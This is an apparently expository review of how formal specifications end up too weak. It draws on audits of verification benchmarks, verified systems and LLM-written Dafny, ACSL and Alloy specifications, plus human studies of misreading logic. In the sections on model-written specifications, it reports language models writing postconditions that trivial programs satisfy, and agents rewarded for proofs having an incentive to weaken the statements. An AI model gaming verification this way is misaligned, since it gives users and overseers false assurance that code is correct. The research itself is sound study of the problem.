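| missing requirement | 8 | 5 | dropping duplicates that should stay |
| missing special case | 4 | 1 | any result for an empty string |
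| unwanted extra requirement | 2 | 1 | avoiding the rest of the condition |

The counts add up to 85 because five of the 80 references have two types of error. Allowing for this overlap, about 32 are weak. Another 24 or so are too strict, because for some inputs they reject the right output, or even every output. Most of the rest require a wrong answer, such as the smallest prime in a list instead of the largest.

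A missing requirement does not always make a postcondition weak. In one task, a program must decide whether a number is the sum of four positive even numbers, but the reference postcondition omits "positive". If the rest of the postcondition determines the answer exactly, a program must return true for some numbers when it should return false.

About a fifth of the benchmark's references (32 of 161) are weak, compared with about 9% of the specifications in the vericoding sample. An earlier automated check flagged only 18 of the 161, including some with other faults.

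Many of the weak references allow programs that do no work. According to their one-line descriptions, nine accept a program that always returns a result such as an empty list, an empty string, 0, −1, "false" or the input itself, and six more are vacuous or always true. Others have omissions that are common in sorting specifications. The reference for a task about rearranging the letters of words does not require the output to be a permutation, and the one for a task about sorting numbers and naming them allows a program to drop repeated elements.

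### What proof attempts revealed

In a separate experiment, the three systems received the references, wrote programs to satisfy them and tried to prove the programs correct. This exposed only about half of the faults. Each column of the table covers the 81 tasks with a faulty reference or function.

| | Claude | GPT-5.4 | Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|
| reported a fault in the specification | 44 | 41 | 39 |
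| proved a program correct | 34 | 33 | 24 |
| of these, among the 17 tasks with errors likely to weaken | 13 | 13 | 8 |
| of these, among the other 64 tasks | 21 | 20 | 16 |

Proof attempts are better at exposing specifications that no program can satisfy than specifications that are too weak, because the intended program also satisfies a weak specification. They may also miss a specification that requires a wrong answer, since a model that can see the specification may write a program that gives that answer.

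The figures fit this explanation. Claude proved a program correct for 76% of the 17 tasks with errors likely to weaken the specification, compared with 33% of the others. But Sosso and colleagues inferred from the type of error whether it weakened the specification, and their group of 17 excludes missing parentheses, which usually do. They call the analysis exploratory, and it does not show how many of the proved programs were trivial.

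### Verified distributed systems

CLEVER's tasks are short programming exercises, and no working software relied on their specifications. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three larger programs that keep copies of data on several computers: IronFleet, written in Dafny, and Verdi and Chapar, written in Coq. All three were research prototypes with machine-checked proofs.

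The researchers read and tested the code for more than eight months and found 16 bugs. None was in the verified protocols that coordinate the computers, although these are notoriously hard to implement. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified code to the network and disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications.

The bug in IronFleet's specification was that it did not require the server to discard duplicate requests. Duplicates occur because a network can deliver the same request twice, and a client may resend a request if it receives no reply. If the server carries out a duplicate of "add 1 to the counter", the counter goes up by 2. IronFleet's server did discard duplicates, but Fonseca and colleagues turned this feature off by changing seven lines of code, and Dafny still accepted the program. They also proved from the specification that a single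 operation could leave the counter at any value.

IronFleet's developers confirmed that the requirement was missing but did not consider this a bug. They already knew about the omission and said that the application running on the server could discard duplicates itself. They also did not consider the requirement part of linearizability, the consistency property they had set out to prove. Fonseca and colleagues replied that applications generally expect such a server to carry out each request exactly once. The developers added a comment to the code to make clear that it does not guarantee this.

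The other specification bug was a vacuous check in one of Chapar's example clients. One user uploads a photo and then a post about it, and anyone who can see the post should also be able to see the photo. In simplified form, the check was:

```
if post == "Uploaded" {
  assert post != "";
}
```

The assertion runs only when `post` contains the word "Uploaded", so it can never fail. It should have tested `photo`. No other assertion in the client correctly checked this property, and Chapar's developers agreed to the correction.

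Neither specification bug made the existing servers return wrong results. Each would have let a future error through.

Specification errors in other verified software may be unrelated to weak postconditions. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) traces all the known problems it discusses to CompCert's specifications and unverified parts. Most of the problems arose in the last step, where the compiler expands and prints assembly instructions.

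### Amazon's C library

Amazon's aws-c-common library provides basic data structures for other Amazon software. Its developers verified it with CBMC, a tool that checks every possible run of a program up to a fixed size. They wrote the specifications in C, using assertions as postconditions. To increase confidence in the specifications, they recommended code review and coverage reports, which show the lines a proof exercises.

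Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year adapting the library's 169 proofs to other tools. Their paper, *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), describes six errors in the specifications, two of which weakened what the proofs checked.

One mistake was in the definition of a valid buffer, a block of memory with a capacity (the number of bytes available) and a length (the number in use). The definition should have required writable memory for the whole capacity, but it required memory only for the length. It therefore accepted a buffer with a capacity of 100 bytes, a length of 0 and no memory. Every correct buffer also satisfied the definition, so unit tests that used it did not reveal the mistake, which remained in the code for at least two years. After Priya and colleagues reported it, Amazon reviewed all its CBMC proofs and fixed numerous related issues.

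The other error was in the proof for a function that swaps two elements of a priority queue. An assertion was supposed to check that the remaining elements stayed the same, but it never ran because it was inside an `if` statement that used "and" instead of "or", so the condition could never be true. This error was also at least two years old. The coverage report had marked the line as not executed, but apparently nobody had acted on it.

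The remaining four errors had different effects. A check for multiplication overflow used the condition for addition overflow, and succeeded only because the proof restricted one of the factors to two values. A comparison function treated an empty string and an empty buffer as different. A precondition described the wrong type of string. A simplified stand-in for a function that deletes table entries did not reduce the number of entries.

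### Missing clauses in a payment system and a security library

Fonseca et al. and Priya et al. looked for specification errors of any kind, and four of the eight they describe were weak or vacuous conditions. In the thesis *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, Ji (2023) looked specifically for omissions by making small changes to verified code and checking which ones the verifier still accepted. The thesis covers two projects: the Diem Payment Network, a set of programs for handling digital payments, and s2n-tls, Amazon's implementation of the TLS protocol for secure internet connections. For each project, a dedicated team of formal-methods experts had written the specifications.

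For Diem, 16 altered versions passed verification, and 13 of them revealed real omissions, which the specification's maintainers then fixed. One of the other three behaved exactly like the original. The last two passed because the specification deliberately required only that the product of two numbers be zero, and either number could be the zero one.

The most serious omission involved the sequence number of an account. Diem's code adds 1 to this number after each transaction. If it did not, someone could submit an old transaction again and the system might repeat the payment, which is called a replay attack. When Ji's tool changed the 1 to a 0, the verifier still accepted the program. The specification needed one more clause, shown here in simplified form:

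```
ensures account.sequence_number == old(account.sequence_number) + 1
```

An ordinary unit test did detect the change, because it compared the sequence numbers before and after a transaction. The test ran just a few concrete transactions, but it checked a security requirement that the proof omitted.

The verifier accepted 348 altered versions of s2n-tls in 72 hours. Ji examined 22 of them and concluded that 21 revealed omissions in the specification and one showed freedom that the specification allowed on purpose. The verifier accepted one version that would crash by dereferencing a null pointer, because the specification did not constrain that pointer. The existing tests did not catch this change either. The developers acknowledged all the reports but had not yet released fixes when Ji wrote the thesis.

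These results do not give a rate for either project. Ji chose the 22 versions partly because they failed ordinary tests, which makes a real omission more likely, so a larger share of the other 326 may be harmless. Several altered versions may also reveal the same missing clause.

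## Weak postconditions written by language models

Unlike those experts, a language model may not attempt a full specification at all, particularly if nobody asks for one.

### Programs verified without a postcondition

*Verified but Vacuous* measures this on a published pipeline in which a language model writes a program in Dafny, Dafny verifies it, and a compiler translates it into Python. The researchers reran the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7, making ten attempts at each problem in three sets of exercises, and assessed the results at three levels. A program reaches Level 1 if Dafny accepts it and Level 2 if its file also contains at least one `ensures` clause. Level 3 is the paper's naming check, which requires an `ensures` clause to name a predicate or function from the specification file.

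| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, as a share of all attempts | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Level 2, as a share of accepted programs | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Level 3, as a share of accepted programs | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

On HumanEval, Dafny accepted 1,625 of 1,640 programs, but it proved nothing about the results of 94.7% of those because they had no `ensures` clause.

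Level 3 tests a naming convention, so the 1.9% is not the rate of meaningful postconditions, as the paper acknowledges. The clause `ensures r == 2 * x` is an exact postcondition for a doubling method, but it fails Level 3 because it names no predicate, while a clause with a trivial predicate passes. The 5.3% is an upper limit on the share of accepted programs with a meaningful postcondition.

Even that figure is weak evidence of what Opus 4.7 can do, because the original pipeline's prompt did not ask for a postcondition. The example in the prompt was a method heading with no postcondition, followed by test cases written as `expect` statements. Dafny assumes during verification that an `expect` condition holds and checks it only when the program runs. The model followed the example. Most of its programs worked, as 92.6% of the attempts passed HumanEval's standard tests, but the 99.1% figure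 is not evidence of this.

The same researchers built their own pipeline, VCG, which rejects any component that fails the naming check. They added the check after an internal audit in which about 27% of the components Dafny had accepted failed it. One of these had incorrect code that returned 0, which satisfied its postcondition, `ensures result >= 0`.

With the check in place, VCG produced 1,080 fully verified programs on a set of Rust exercises called MBPP-Rust, and 124 of them (11.48%) failed tests that the model had not seen. On LeetCode problems from the VeriContest benchmark, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed. Such a failure could come from a weak postcondition, a postcondition that requires the wrong answer, a fault in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or an error in the tests. The paper doesn't estimate how many failures each of these caused.

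Working code can also have a bad specification. The other 1,316 VeriContest programs were verified and passed the tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) passed separate checks of their preconditions and postconditions.

### Specifications that a default value satisfies

In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) measure weakness more directly. They call a specification weak if it allows two different results for the same valid input. To prove that a specification is weak, they look for a second program that Dafny also accepts and an input on which the two programs give different results.

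Most of their specifications come from *VeriEquivBench*, a benchmark that Zeng, Che and colleagues (2025) built with Claude Sonnet 4. For each programming exercise, the model first translated the description into a specification, which the benchmark labels "strong". The model then wrote verified code with a second specification, labeled "weak" because Zeng and colleagues expected it to be incomplete.

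Silva and colleagues proved that 252 (70.2%) of the 359 specifications labeled "strong" in single-method files were weak. One of the weak specifications was for a method that calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is longer than a given distance. Its only postcondition was `ensures result >= 0`. For a ladder with one rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the benchmark's code returns 462, but Dafny also accepts a method that always returns 0.

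Equally trivial programs satisfy many of the other weak specifications. In a random sample of 491 methods from the benchmark, with both labels, 431 had weak specifications. For 68.7% of those, Dafny accepted a version that only assigned default values, such as 0, to the outputs, even though that version gave a different result from the original code on some input. These methods make up about 60% of the whole sample.

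These rates probably overstate how often the model writes weak specifications. Silva and colleagues excluded 2,612 methods that Dafny could not verify, and a weak specification is easier to verify than a strong one. Zeng and colleagues report that their detailed specifications generally did not pass the verifier, so they added the second version. The definition of weakness also includes specifications that are loose on purpose.

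The "weak" and "strong" labels are both unreliable. Silva and colleagues read ten specifications that were labeled "weak" but allowed only one result, and all ten matched their task descriptions. For five of those tasks, the version labeled "strong" had no postcondition.

Weak specifications were less common on simpler tasks, even with older models. The study also covered 218 methods that GPT-4 and PaLM-2 had written for short beginners' exercises, and 51 of them (23%) had weak specifications.

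### Assertions that are true but exclude little

Language models can also write assertions inside a program, which state what should be true at an intermediate step. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (Le-Anh, Le and Nguyen, 2026) tests three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an older family of open models, on 150 programming-contest problems. It measures correctness, the share of correct runs on which an assertion holds, and completeness, the share of mutants the assertion rejects. Completeness counts only mutants whose change comes before the assertion and could affect it.

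| Model | Inline assertions: correct | Inline assertions: complete | Postconditions: correct | Postconditions: complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 14 billion | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.19 |
| 32 billion | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.77 | 0.24 |
| 32 billion, after extra training | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.46 |

The correctness of postconditions rose from 0.54 for the smallest model to 0.77 for the largest, but their completeness fell from 0.32 to 0.24. The larger models' postconditions were less often false, but they didn't rule out more wrong behavior. For example, `assert len(intervals) >= 0` is true of any list.

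On average across the three models, only 39.3% of assertions rejected any mutants. A completeness of 0.26 does not mean that 74% of the assertions were useless, since an assertion can be useful without catching every fault.

Le-Anh and colleagues then trained the models on assertions that held on every correct run and rejected at least 90% of the relevant mutants. The share that rejected at least one mutant rose to 83.4%. Selecting training assertions for completeness raised this share much more than using a larger model did.

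### Specifications misled by faulty code

A model that can see the program may describe what the code does instead of what it should do. Suppose a function should return the larger of two non-negative numbers, a and b, but returns their sum. There are then two ways for a bad postcondition to let the function pass:

| Postcondition | Does the faulty function satisfy it? | Type |
|---|---|---|
| the result is the larger of a and b | no | faithful |
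| the result is at least a | yes | weak |
| the result is a + b | yes | misled |

The misled postcondition allows exactly one result for each input, so the definition in *DafnyCert* would classify it as strong.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often each type occurs. They collected 903 faulty C programs submitted to programming contests and gave each one, with its task description, to three models without saying that the code was wrong. The models wrote specifications in ACSL, a specification language for C, and the verifier Frama-C checked the programs against them. Because the programs were faulty, verification should fail whenever the specification is faithful.

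| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| specifications with valid syntax | 727 | 490 | 513 |
| faithful | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| wrong for another reason | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| unclassified | 303 | 82 | 116 |

Each model wrote a faithful specification for about a quarter of the 903 programs. Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for all three models, and by more than four to one for GPT-5.5.

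Still, 6 out of 727 is a poor estimate of how often GPT-5.5 writes weak postconditions. The study counts a specification as weak only if the faulty program passes verification, and many proofs fail for other reasons. For programs with no branches or loops, 25 of the three models' 210 valid specifications were weak and 35 were misled. For programs with nested loops, 3 of 424 were weak and 2 were misled. Frama-C could rarely complete a proof for nested loops even when the program was correct, so the study would have missed most weak postconditions there.

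The classification is also approximate. Wang and colleagues assigned the types automatically, using up to 40 test cases per program, and these types agreed only moderately with human judgments on a sample of 150. GPT-5.5 tended to write complex specifications, which may explain why so many of its results remained unclassified. Some of the unclassified results could be faithful. The researchers also turned off the models' thinking mode, which may have lowered the scores.

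A further experiment with 500 correct programs suggests why models copy code. When the models saw both the description and the code, 18.5% of their specifications passed verification, compared with 22.7% when they saw only the code. One task was to count the cells in a diamond-shaped figure that grows by a layer at each step. Given both the description and the code, GPT-5.5 defined the count step by step, and Frama-C could not prove that the program's formula matched. Given only the code, it copied the formula `2*n*(n-1)+1` into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded immediately. The formula was correct, but copying a wrong one would have made the proof just as easy.

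### Assertions that restate a definition

Some generated properties exclude nothing at all. Wayne (2026), in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, examines a project with AI-written specifications in Alloy, a modeling language whose tool searches for counterexamples among small cases. The project concerns snapshots of data that one computer imports from another. In simplified form, the Alloy file contains one definition and two assertions:

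```
canImport  =  unsignedAllowed or signed

assertion 1:  not unsignedAllowed and not signed  implies  not canImport
assertion 2:  signed  implies  canImport
```

The names of the assertions in the file suggest security rules: the policy must deny unsigned imports and may accept signed ones. But `canImport` is defined as true when the policy allows unsigned snapshots or the snapshot is signed. Substituting that definition turns the first assertion into "if neither condition is true, then it is false that at least one is true" and the second into "if a snapshot is signed, then unsigned snapshots are allowed or it is signed". Both are true for every policy and snapshot, so they can reveal only an error in the definition.

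A more useful assertion would connect `canImport` to something outside its definition. In the Alloy file, each snapshot has a `signed` field and a set of signatures, but nothing links the two. For example, an assertion could require that, when the policy forbids unsigned imports, every snapshot that passes `canImport` has at least one signature. Alloy could then find a counterexample, a snapshot with `signed` set to true and no signatures.

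The file also did not compile, because it lacked the line that loads Alloy's Boolean type. Wayne concludes that the project's author never ran it. Running it would have exposed the missing line but not the empty assertions, because no counterexample to them exists.

The project's specification in TLA+, a language for describing systems that change over time, has a similar property. It requires `decision` to be "block" whenever `gadgetDetected` is true. One step sets `gadgetDetected` to true and `decision` to "block", which guarantees the property by construction.

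Wayne calls such properties "obvious" because they fail only after a simple mistake, such as forgetting to update a variable. "Subtle" properties can fail because of concurrency or a sequence of steps that each look harmless. Wayne, who works with clients on formal specifications, sees only obvious properties in almost every AI-written specification, though this is an experienced practitioner's impression, not a count.

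In one exception, a distributed-systems expert used AI to write a specification that rules out stale reads, meaning that a read must not return an older version of the data than one already committed. The expert's skill and an existing specification of the same system in another language may have helped. But Wayne and a client explicitly asked Claude for a good liveness property (a statement that something eventually happens) and could not get one. Wayne wrote this in March 2026 and warned that it might be out of date by June.

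### Better results on small tasks

Strong models do much better when asked for a complete specification of a small, clearly described program. When Sosso and colleagues audited CLEVER, they found that models wrote valid specifications for up to 98.8% of the entries, while far fewer of the benchmark's human-written specifications were valid.

*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports lower scores on VERINA, another set of Lean tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 59.0% of the tasks when it wrote each specification in one attempt, and on 72.2% when it could review and revise its own work. The best method reached 86.6% by splitting each task description into separate requirements and repairing the specification whenever it failed a test of one of them.

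Self-review did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller model, scored 27.0% with self-review, down from 29.3%, but 50.3% with the full method.

Contest problems are harder to specify. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) gives models 581 problems from the contest site Codeforces and asks for a precondition and a postcondition in Verus. A specification succeeds only if it accepts every valid input and correct output in the tests and rejects every invalid input and incorrect output. Many of the wrong cases come from contestants' attempts to break one another's programs, so they reflect real mistakes.

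| Model | Accepts everything it should | Also rejects everything it should |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |

The gap between the columns consists of specifications that are correct but incomplete. For GPT-5.3-Codex, they make up about a quarter of the specifications that accepted everything they should. Some have a sound postcondition but a precondition that allows invalid inputs, which makes the program harder to write but does not help a trivial program. Others have weak postconditions. In one task, the output had to consist of pairs of numbers with no common factor, and a model's postcondition accepted pairs that had one. In another task, the postcondition accepted a rectangle that was not the best available.

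These failures often occurred on problems the model could solve. *Verus-SpecGym* examined 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a bad specification, all with a single correct output for each input. The model wrote a correct Python program for 153 of them. It also approved 49 of its own specifications when asked to assess 191 that compiled but were wrong.

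## Why expert readers miss the gap

The people who wrote the reference specifications for *CLEVER* spent an average of 25 minutes on each one, and another 15 minutes reviewing each other's work. They set out to close the loopholes that had let trivial programs pass in an earlier benchmark. Yet their paper prints a specification with such a loophole as an example of good practice. The function takes a list q and a number w. It should return true exactly when q is a palindrome (the same forwards and backwards) and its sum is at most w. In simplified notation, the postcondition is:

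```
(result → palindrome q) ∧
(result → sum q ≤ w) ∧
(¬ palindrome q → ¬ result) ∧
(¬ (sum q ≤ w) → ¬ result)
```

A function that always returns false satisfies all four clauses, because none of them requires a true result. The two that begin with `¬` ("not") only restate the two above them, though they look like the opposite direction. "If the result is true, q is a palindrome" and "if q is not a palindrome, the result is false" both rule out a true result when q is not a palindrome. The missing clause is `palindrome q ∧ sum q ≤ w → result`.

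Sosso and colleagues list this task among the 80 with faulty references, but the paper's nine authors had published it as a model. Expert readers could miss such a gap for six reasons: a weak postcondition causes no errors, readers compare it only with the program they have in mind, omissions are hard to see, people misread logical notation, a full specification takes more work to prove, and specifiers disagree about what a specification is for. Several of these reasons can apply to the same specification.

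### Weak postconditions cause no errors

Trying to prove a correct program exposes a postcondition that is too strict, but the proof succeeds if the postcondition is too weak, so its author gets no warning. CertiK, a firm that audits smart contracts (programs that hold and move money on a blockchain), describes such a case. Its auditors usually struggle to convince the verifier, Move Prover, of something that seems obviously true, but this time it accepted their specification. They discovered the fault only because they then deliberately added a bug to the code, and Move Prover accepted the buggy code too.

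If this explanation is right, authors should find and repair most overly strict specifications early, and the remaining faults should mostly be weaknesses. Many of the faulty *CLEVER* references are too strict, which seems to contradict this, but hardly anyone had attempted the proofs that could have revealed the problem. According to Sosso and colleagues, the benchmark includes a Lean program for only 43 of its 161 tasks and a complete correctness proof for only four. Of those four, only the palindrome task has a faulty reference. Somebody had proved a program correct against its postcondition and the gap remained, as the explanation predicts, although this is a single case.

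The 43 programs were not much of a check either. The benchmark's tests can run a program but not a specification, and most of the programs had no proof that they met their specifications. In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues had AI provers attempt the missing proofs, which exposed errors in 16 of the 43 tasks, more in the specifications than in the programs.

One-sided feedback explains why a successful proof does not reveal a weak postcondition, but not why an author and a reviewer could both read the palindrome clauses beforehand and see nothing wrong. A finished proof can also leave other kinds of error in place. Only four of the eight specification errors researchers described in the verified distributed systems and Amazon's C library were weak or vacuous conditions.

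### Readers compare clauses with the intended program

A natural way to review a postcondition is to check each clause against a correct program. All four palindrome clauses pass this check. It finds clauses that are wrong or too strict, but even a careful reader can't use it to find a weak one, because a weak postcondition can accept every correct output. To find the gap, a reader has to think of a wrong output and check whether any clause excludes it.

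Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people judge specifications written in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must hold during given periods of time. They recruited 62 adults and showed each of them 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to avoid the red team's robots, which did not move, reach a flag and bring it home. Each case combined a starting position with a specification for blue's plan, and participants chose one of three answers:

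- Every plan that meets the specification wins.
- No plan can meet the specification.
- Some plan meets the specification but loses.

The last answer describes a weak specification, such as one that requires the robot to reach the flag but not to bring it home. Participants had a reason to try, since they earned a $5 fee plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the highest scorers received another $25.

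Participants answered 45% of the cases correctly on average, compared with 33% expected from guessing evenly among three answers. They were right more often than not about specifications that guaranteed a win, but wrong more often than not about those that allowed a loss, and both differences were large. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of considering every plan the specification allowed. Participants may also have preferred to answer "valid", since earlier research found that people process negative information more slowly. Both habits lead readers to approve weak specifications.

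Siu and colleagues found that participants who were more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 most familiar participants were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Participants preferred formulas translated into English, but the translations did not significantly improve their scores, so unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle.

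The 45% is not an estimate for professional reviewers, because most participants had little experience with formal methods and the game was new to all of them. Siu and colleagues point out that even experts get little practice in checking specifications by hand. In a follow-up, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a teaching method built on practice. In their subtitle, they call the logic "still tricky", "even when showing your work".

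Professional readers may also be more trusting than the participants in the 2023 experiment, where half of the specifications were invalid. Someone reading about a well-known verified system expects few faults, partly because, as Keles notes, other researchers have reviewed it and built on it.

Readers can also miss the gap when they compare a specification with its source piece by piece. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. A model had to translate the deliberately false step "3ˣ = 5, so 3ˣ⁺² = 51" into Lean. The correct value is 45. The model's theorem contained both equations but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is vacuously true. A reader who compared only the equations would find that they match.

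### Omissions are hard to see

To notice a missing clause, a reader has to remember the requirement without a prompt, whereas a wrong clause is there to examine. The habit of checking clauses against a correct program would also lead readers to miss weak postconditions, so the two explanations are hard to separate. To tell them apart, researchers would have to plant missing clauses and wrong clauses in similar specifications and compare how often the same readers find each.

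An experiment by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, summarized by Siu and colleagues, provides some indirect evidence. Students in a course on specification and verification read specifications in Z, a notation based on set theory. They interpreted symbols correctly 89% of the time, logical implications 79%, and incomplete operations only 63%. The questions also differed in other ways, so the low score may not be due to the incompleteness.

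A more telling result concerns readers who fill in a missing word. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, asked people to explain formulas of linear temporal logic in English. One formula was about a red light:

```
red → X X X red
```

`X` means "at the next moment". The formula requires only that if the light is on at the first moment, it is also on at the fourth. It would need `G` ("at every moment") in front to apply every time the light is on. In 16 answers, people read the formula as if the `G` were there. Eight of those answers came from a group of 57 students, four from a group of 11, and four from a group of 29 researchers. Only about 17 of the researchers would have seen this formula, because each received a random selection.

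If a specification's author had forgotten the `G`, these readers would have supplied the missing requirement and explained the formula as the author intended it, so neither they nor the author would have noticed the gap.

### People misread and miswrite logic

Greenman and colleagues also asked students and researchers to translate in the other direction, from English into a formula. The students were taking, or had recently taken, a university course in applied logic. The 29 researchers had all used temporal logic before, and 22 of them worked at least partly in formal methods.

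*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by some of the same researchers (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues), tested more groups, including people at a specialist symposium on temporal logic for AI. It covered both ordinary temporal logic and a version for runs that end. The top three rows of the table come from the earlier study and the rest from the later one.

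| Group | People | Wrong explanations of formulas | Wrong formulas written |
|---|---|---|---|
| logic students, 2021 | 57 | 23% | 47% |
| researchers, 2021 | 29 | 15% | 28% |
| logic students, 2022 | 11 | 24% | 47% |
| students trained in both versions, 2023 | 22 | 16% | 21% |
| students trained in both versions, 2024 | 18 | 16% | 25% |
| symposium participants, 2023 | 24 | 20% | 34% |
| embedded-systems students, before a lecture | 31 | 48% | 66% |
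| embedded-systems students, after it | 24 | 39% | 63% |

The groups answered different sets of questions, so small differences between rows mean little. The researchers did better than the logic students in the earlier study, but they still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong. The symposium participants did no better than the trained students. However, the students had just attended lectures on the material and did the test as homework, while the researchers had 15 minutes set aside at a conference, although some finished later. The result therefore doesn't show that expertise is useless.

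Every group made more mistakes writing formulas than explaining them, and the writing mistakes often produced weak specifications. In the earlier study, 64 of the 398 written formulas mishandled "always", usually by leaving it out. For example, someone who wanted a light to stay on forever might require only that it be on now. Another 42 formulas left out some other constraint.

The Lean mistakes in the *CLEVER* references also fit this explanation. But they made some specifications too strict and others too weak, so they better explain why experts write faulty specifications than why weak ones in particular go unnoticed.

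Everyday language may be part of the problem. If a parent says "you can have dessert if you finish your dinner", the child also understands that there is no dessert otherwise. In logic, "if" doesn't imply this, and a reader who assumes it does will think the palindrome postcondition is complete. Vinter and colleagues, whose work Siu and colleagues also summarize, found that computer scientists trained in Z often reasoned about specifications as they would about ordinary language, especially when the specifications referred to real things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than type of training did.

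### Full specifications take more work to prove

A stronger postcondition gives its author more to prove, as the permutation clause for a sort shows. Suppose an insertion sort is working on [2, 5, 3]. It saves the 3, moves the 5 one place right to give [2, 5, 5], and then writes the 3 into the middle. Before that last write, the array contains two 5s and no 3, so "the array is a permutation of the input" cannot be the loop invariant. The author needs a more complicated invariant, that the array would be a permutation of the input if the saved value were written into the gap. Proving the ordering clause alone does not require this invariant.

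The early omissions in Hoare's proof of FIND and the magic-square proof fit this explanation, since both arose from tedious or difficult proof work.

However, the effort of writing proofs cannot explain most of the weak references in *CLEVER*, because their authors were not going to prove anything about them. They wrote proofs for only a small sample of tasks, each 10 to 225 lines long. Effort also cannot explain omissions that would have been easy to fix, such as Diem's missing clause about sequence numbers. It does help to explain why so few strict references were found.

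Effort may influence language models more strongly. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement, and the training experiments with Dafny specifications produced this behavior.

### Specifiers disagree about what a specification is for

Xu (2024), in *Research Report*, describes how industrial developers who were experienced programmers but new to formal verification learned to write specifications for Diem. Xu found three popular views of a specification among them. Some saw it as a contract with users, some as an extension of the type system, and some as a description of a system's allowed states and transitions.

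The view a developer holds affects which clauses they write. Xu's main example is a function that transfers money between two accounts. The table pairs each view with conditions from that example and adds a test of whether a transfer function that does nothing would satisfy those conditions.

| View of a specification | Conditions in Xu's example | Does a function that does nothing pass? |
|---|---|---|
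| contract with users | the payer's balance falls by the amount and the payee's rises by it | no |
| extension of the type system | every balance is above zero | yes |
| description of states and changes | balances stay between 5 and 10,000, and money that leaves one account arrives in another | yes |

Xu most strongly recommends conditions on states and changes, because they captured Diem's most critical safety requirements in relatively few lines. But a program that does nothing also meets safety requirements, so these conditions cannot replace a postcondition for the transfer itself. Xu's complete example includes all three types of condition.

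Disagreement can also leave a project with many specifications that add little. Diem had 8,372 lines of specifications. Xu estimates that about 800 lines protected the most critical properties and about 500 helped the verifier. Others, by Xu's account, repeated what the code did, and most of these were conditions on internal functions. A reader could easily take the total as a sign of thoroughness.

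Another of Xu's examples is a function that should add 1 to every number in a list. The postcondition requires each number in the final list to be 1 more than the old number in the same position, but it does not require the length to stay the same, so code that also deletes the last number passes. Xu says the specification looks benign and is what a beginner might write. In Xu's view, a specification should establish that a function does its job and nothing else, but Move's specifications for single functions are not expressive enough to guarantee that it does nothing else.

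This explanation has the least evidence. Xu worked with the team that developed Move Prover, calls the interpretation of the examples subjective, and planned user studies to test it. The report shows that developers held different views but does not measure whether those views led to weak postconditions. The explanation fits the dispute over duplicate requests in IronFleet, whose developers thought the missing requirement was outside the specification's purpose, but not the *CLEVER* references, which were all intended to be complete specifications.

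### More readers or a different task

The table lists the explanations from most to least supported. For each one, it gives the expected effect of adding reviewers who read the specification in the usual way.

| Explanation | Would more readers help? | What else would help? |
|---|---|---|
| weak postconditions cause no errors | not if they only confirm that a correct program passes | trying a wrong program |
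| readers compare clauses with the intended program | very little | looking for a wrong output that passes |
| people misread and miswrite logic | yes, especially experienced readers | comparing the formula with concrete examples |
| omissions are hard to see | somewhat, if different readers remember different requirements | listing the requirements before reading the specification |
| full specifications take more work to prove | no | help with the proofs |
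| specifiers disagree about the purpose | only if they discuss it | agreeing on the purpose first |

One-sided feedback comes first because its central claim follows from Hoare's rule of consequence. The habit of checking clauses against a correct program comes second because the capture-the-flag experiment tested directly for weak specifications, though with few experts. Misunderstandings of logic come third because they explain strict specifications as well as weak ones, although researchers have measured them in more people, including specialists.

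An extra reader helps less if readers miss the same gaps. If each reader independently found 30% of the gaps, five readers together would find 83%. If the same gaps misled all five in the same way, together they would find no more than one reader would alone.

The audit by Sosso and colleagues gives a small test of this, with language models as the readers. Over all its attempts, GPT-5.4 flagged 76 of the 81 tasks with a faulty reference or function, and Kimi flagged 62. If their misses had been independent, Kimi would have caught about four of the five tasks that GPT-5.4 missed, but it caught only one. Five cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that a second reader with the same task adds less than its own success rate implies.

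Changing the task helped the stronger of the two models more. GPT-5.4's proof attempts exposed faults in 41 references. When it compared each reference with its own specification, it flagged 70 in one run and 75 in another, and at most eight of these were sound. Kimi improved much less, from 39 to 45 in one run and not at all in the other.

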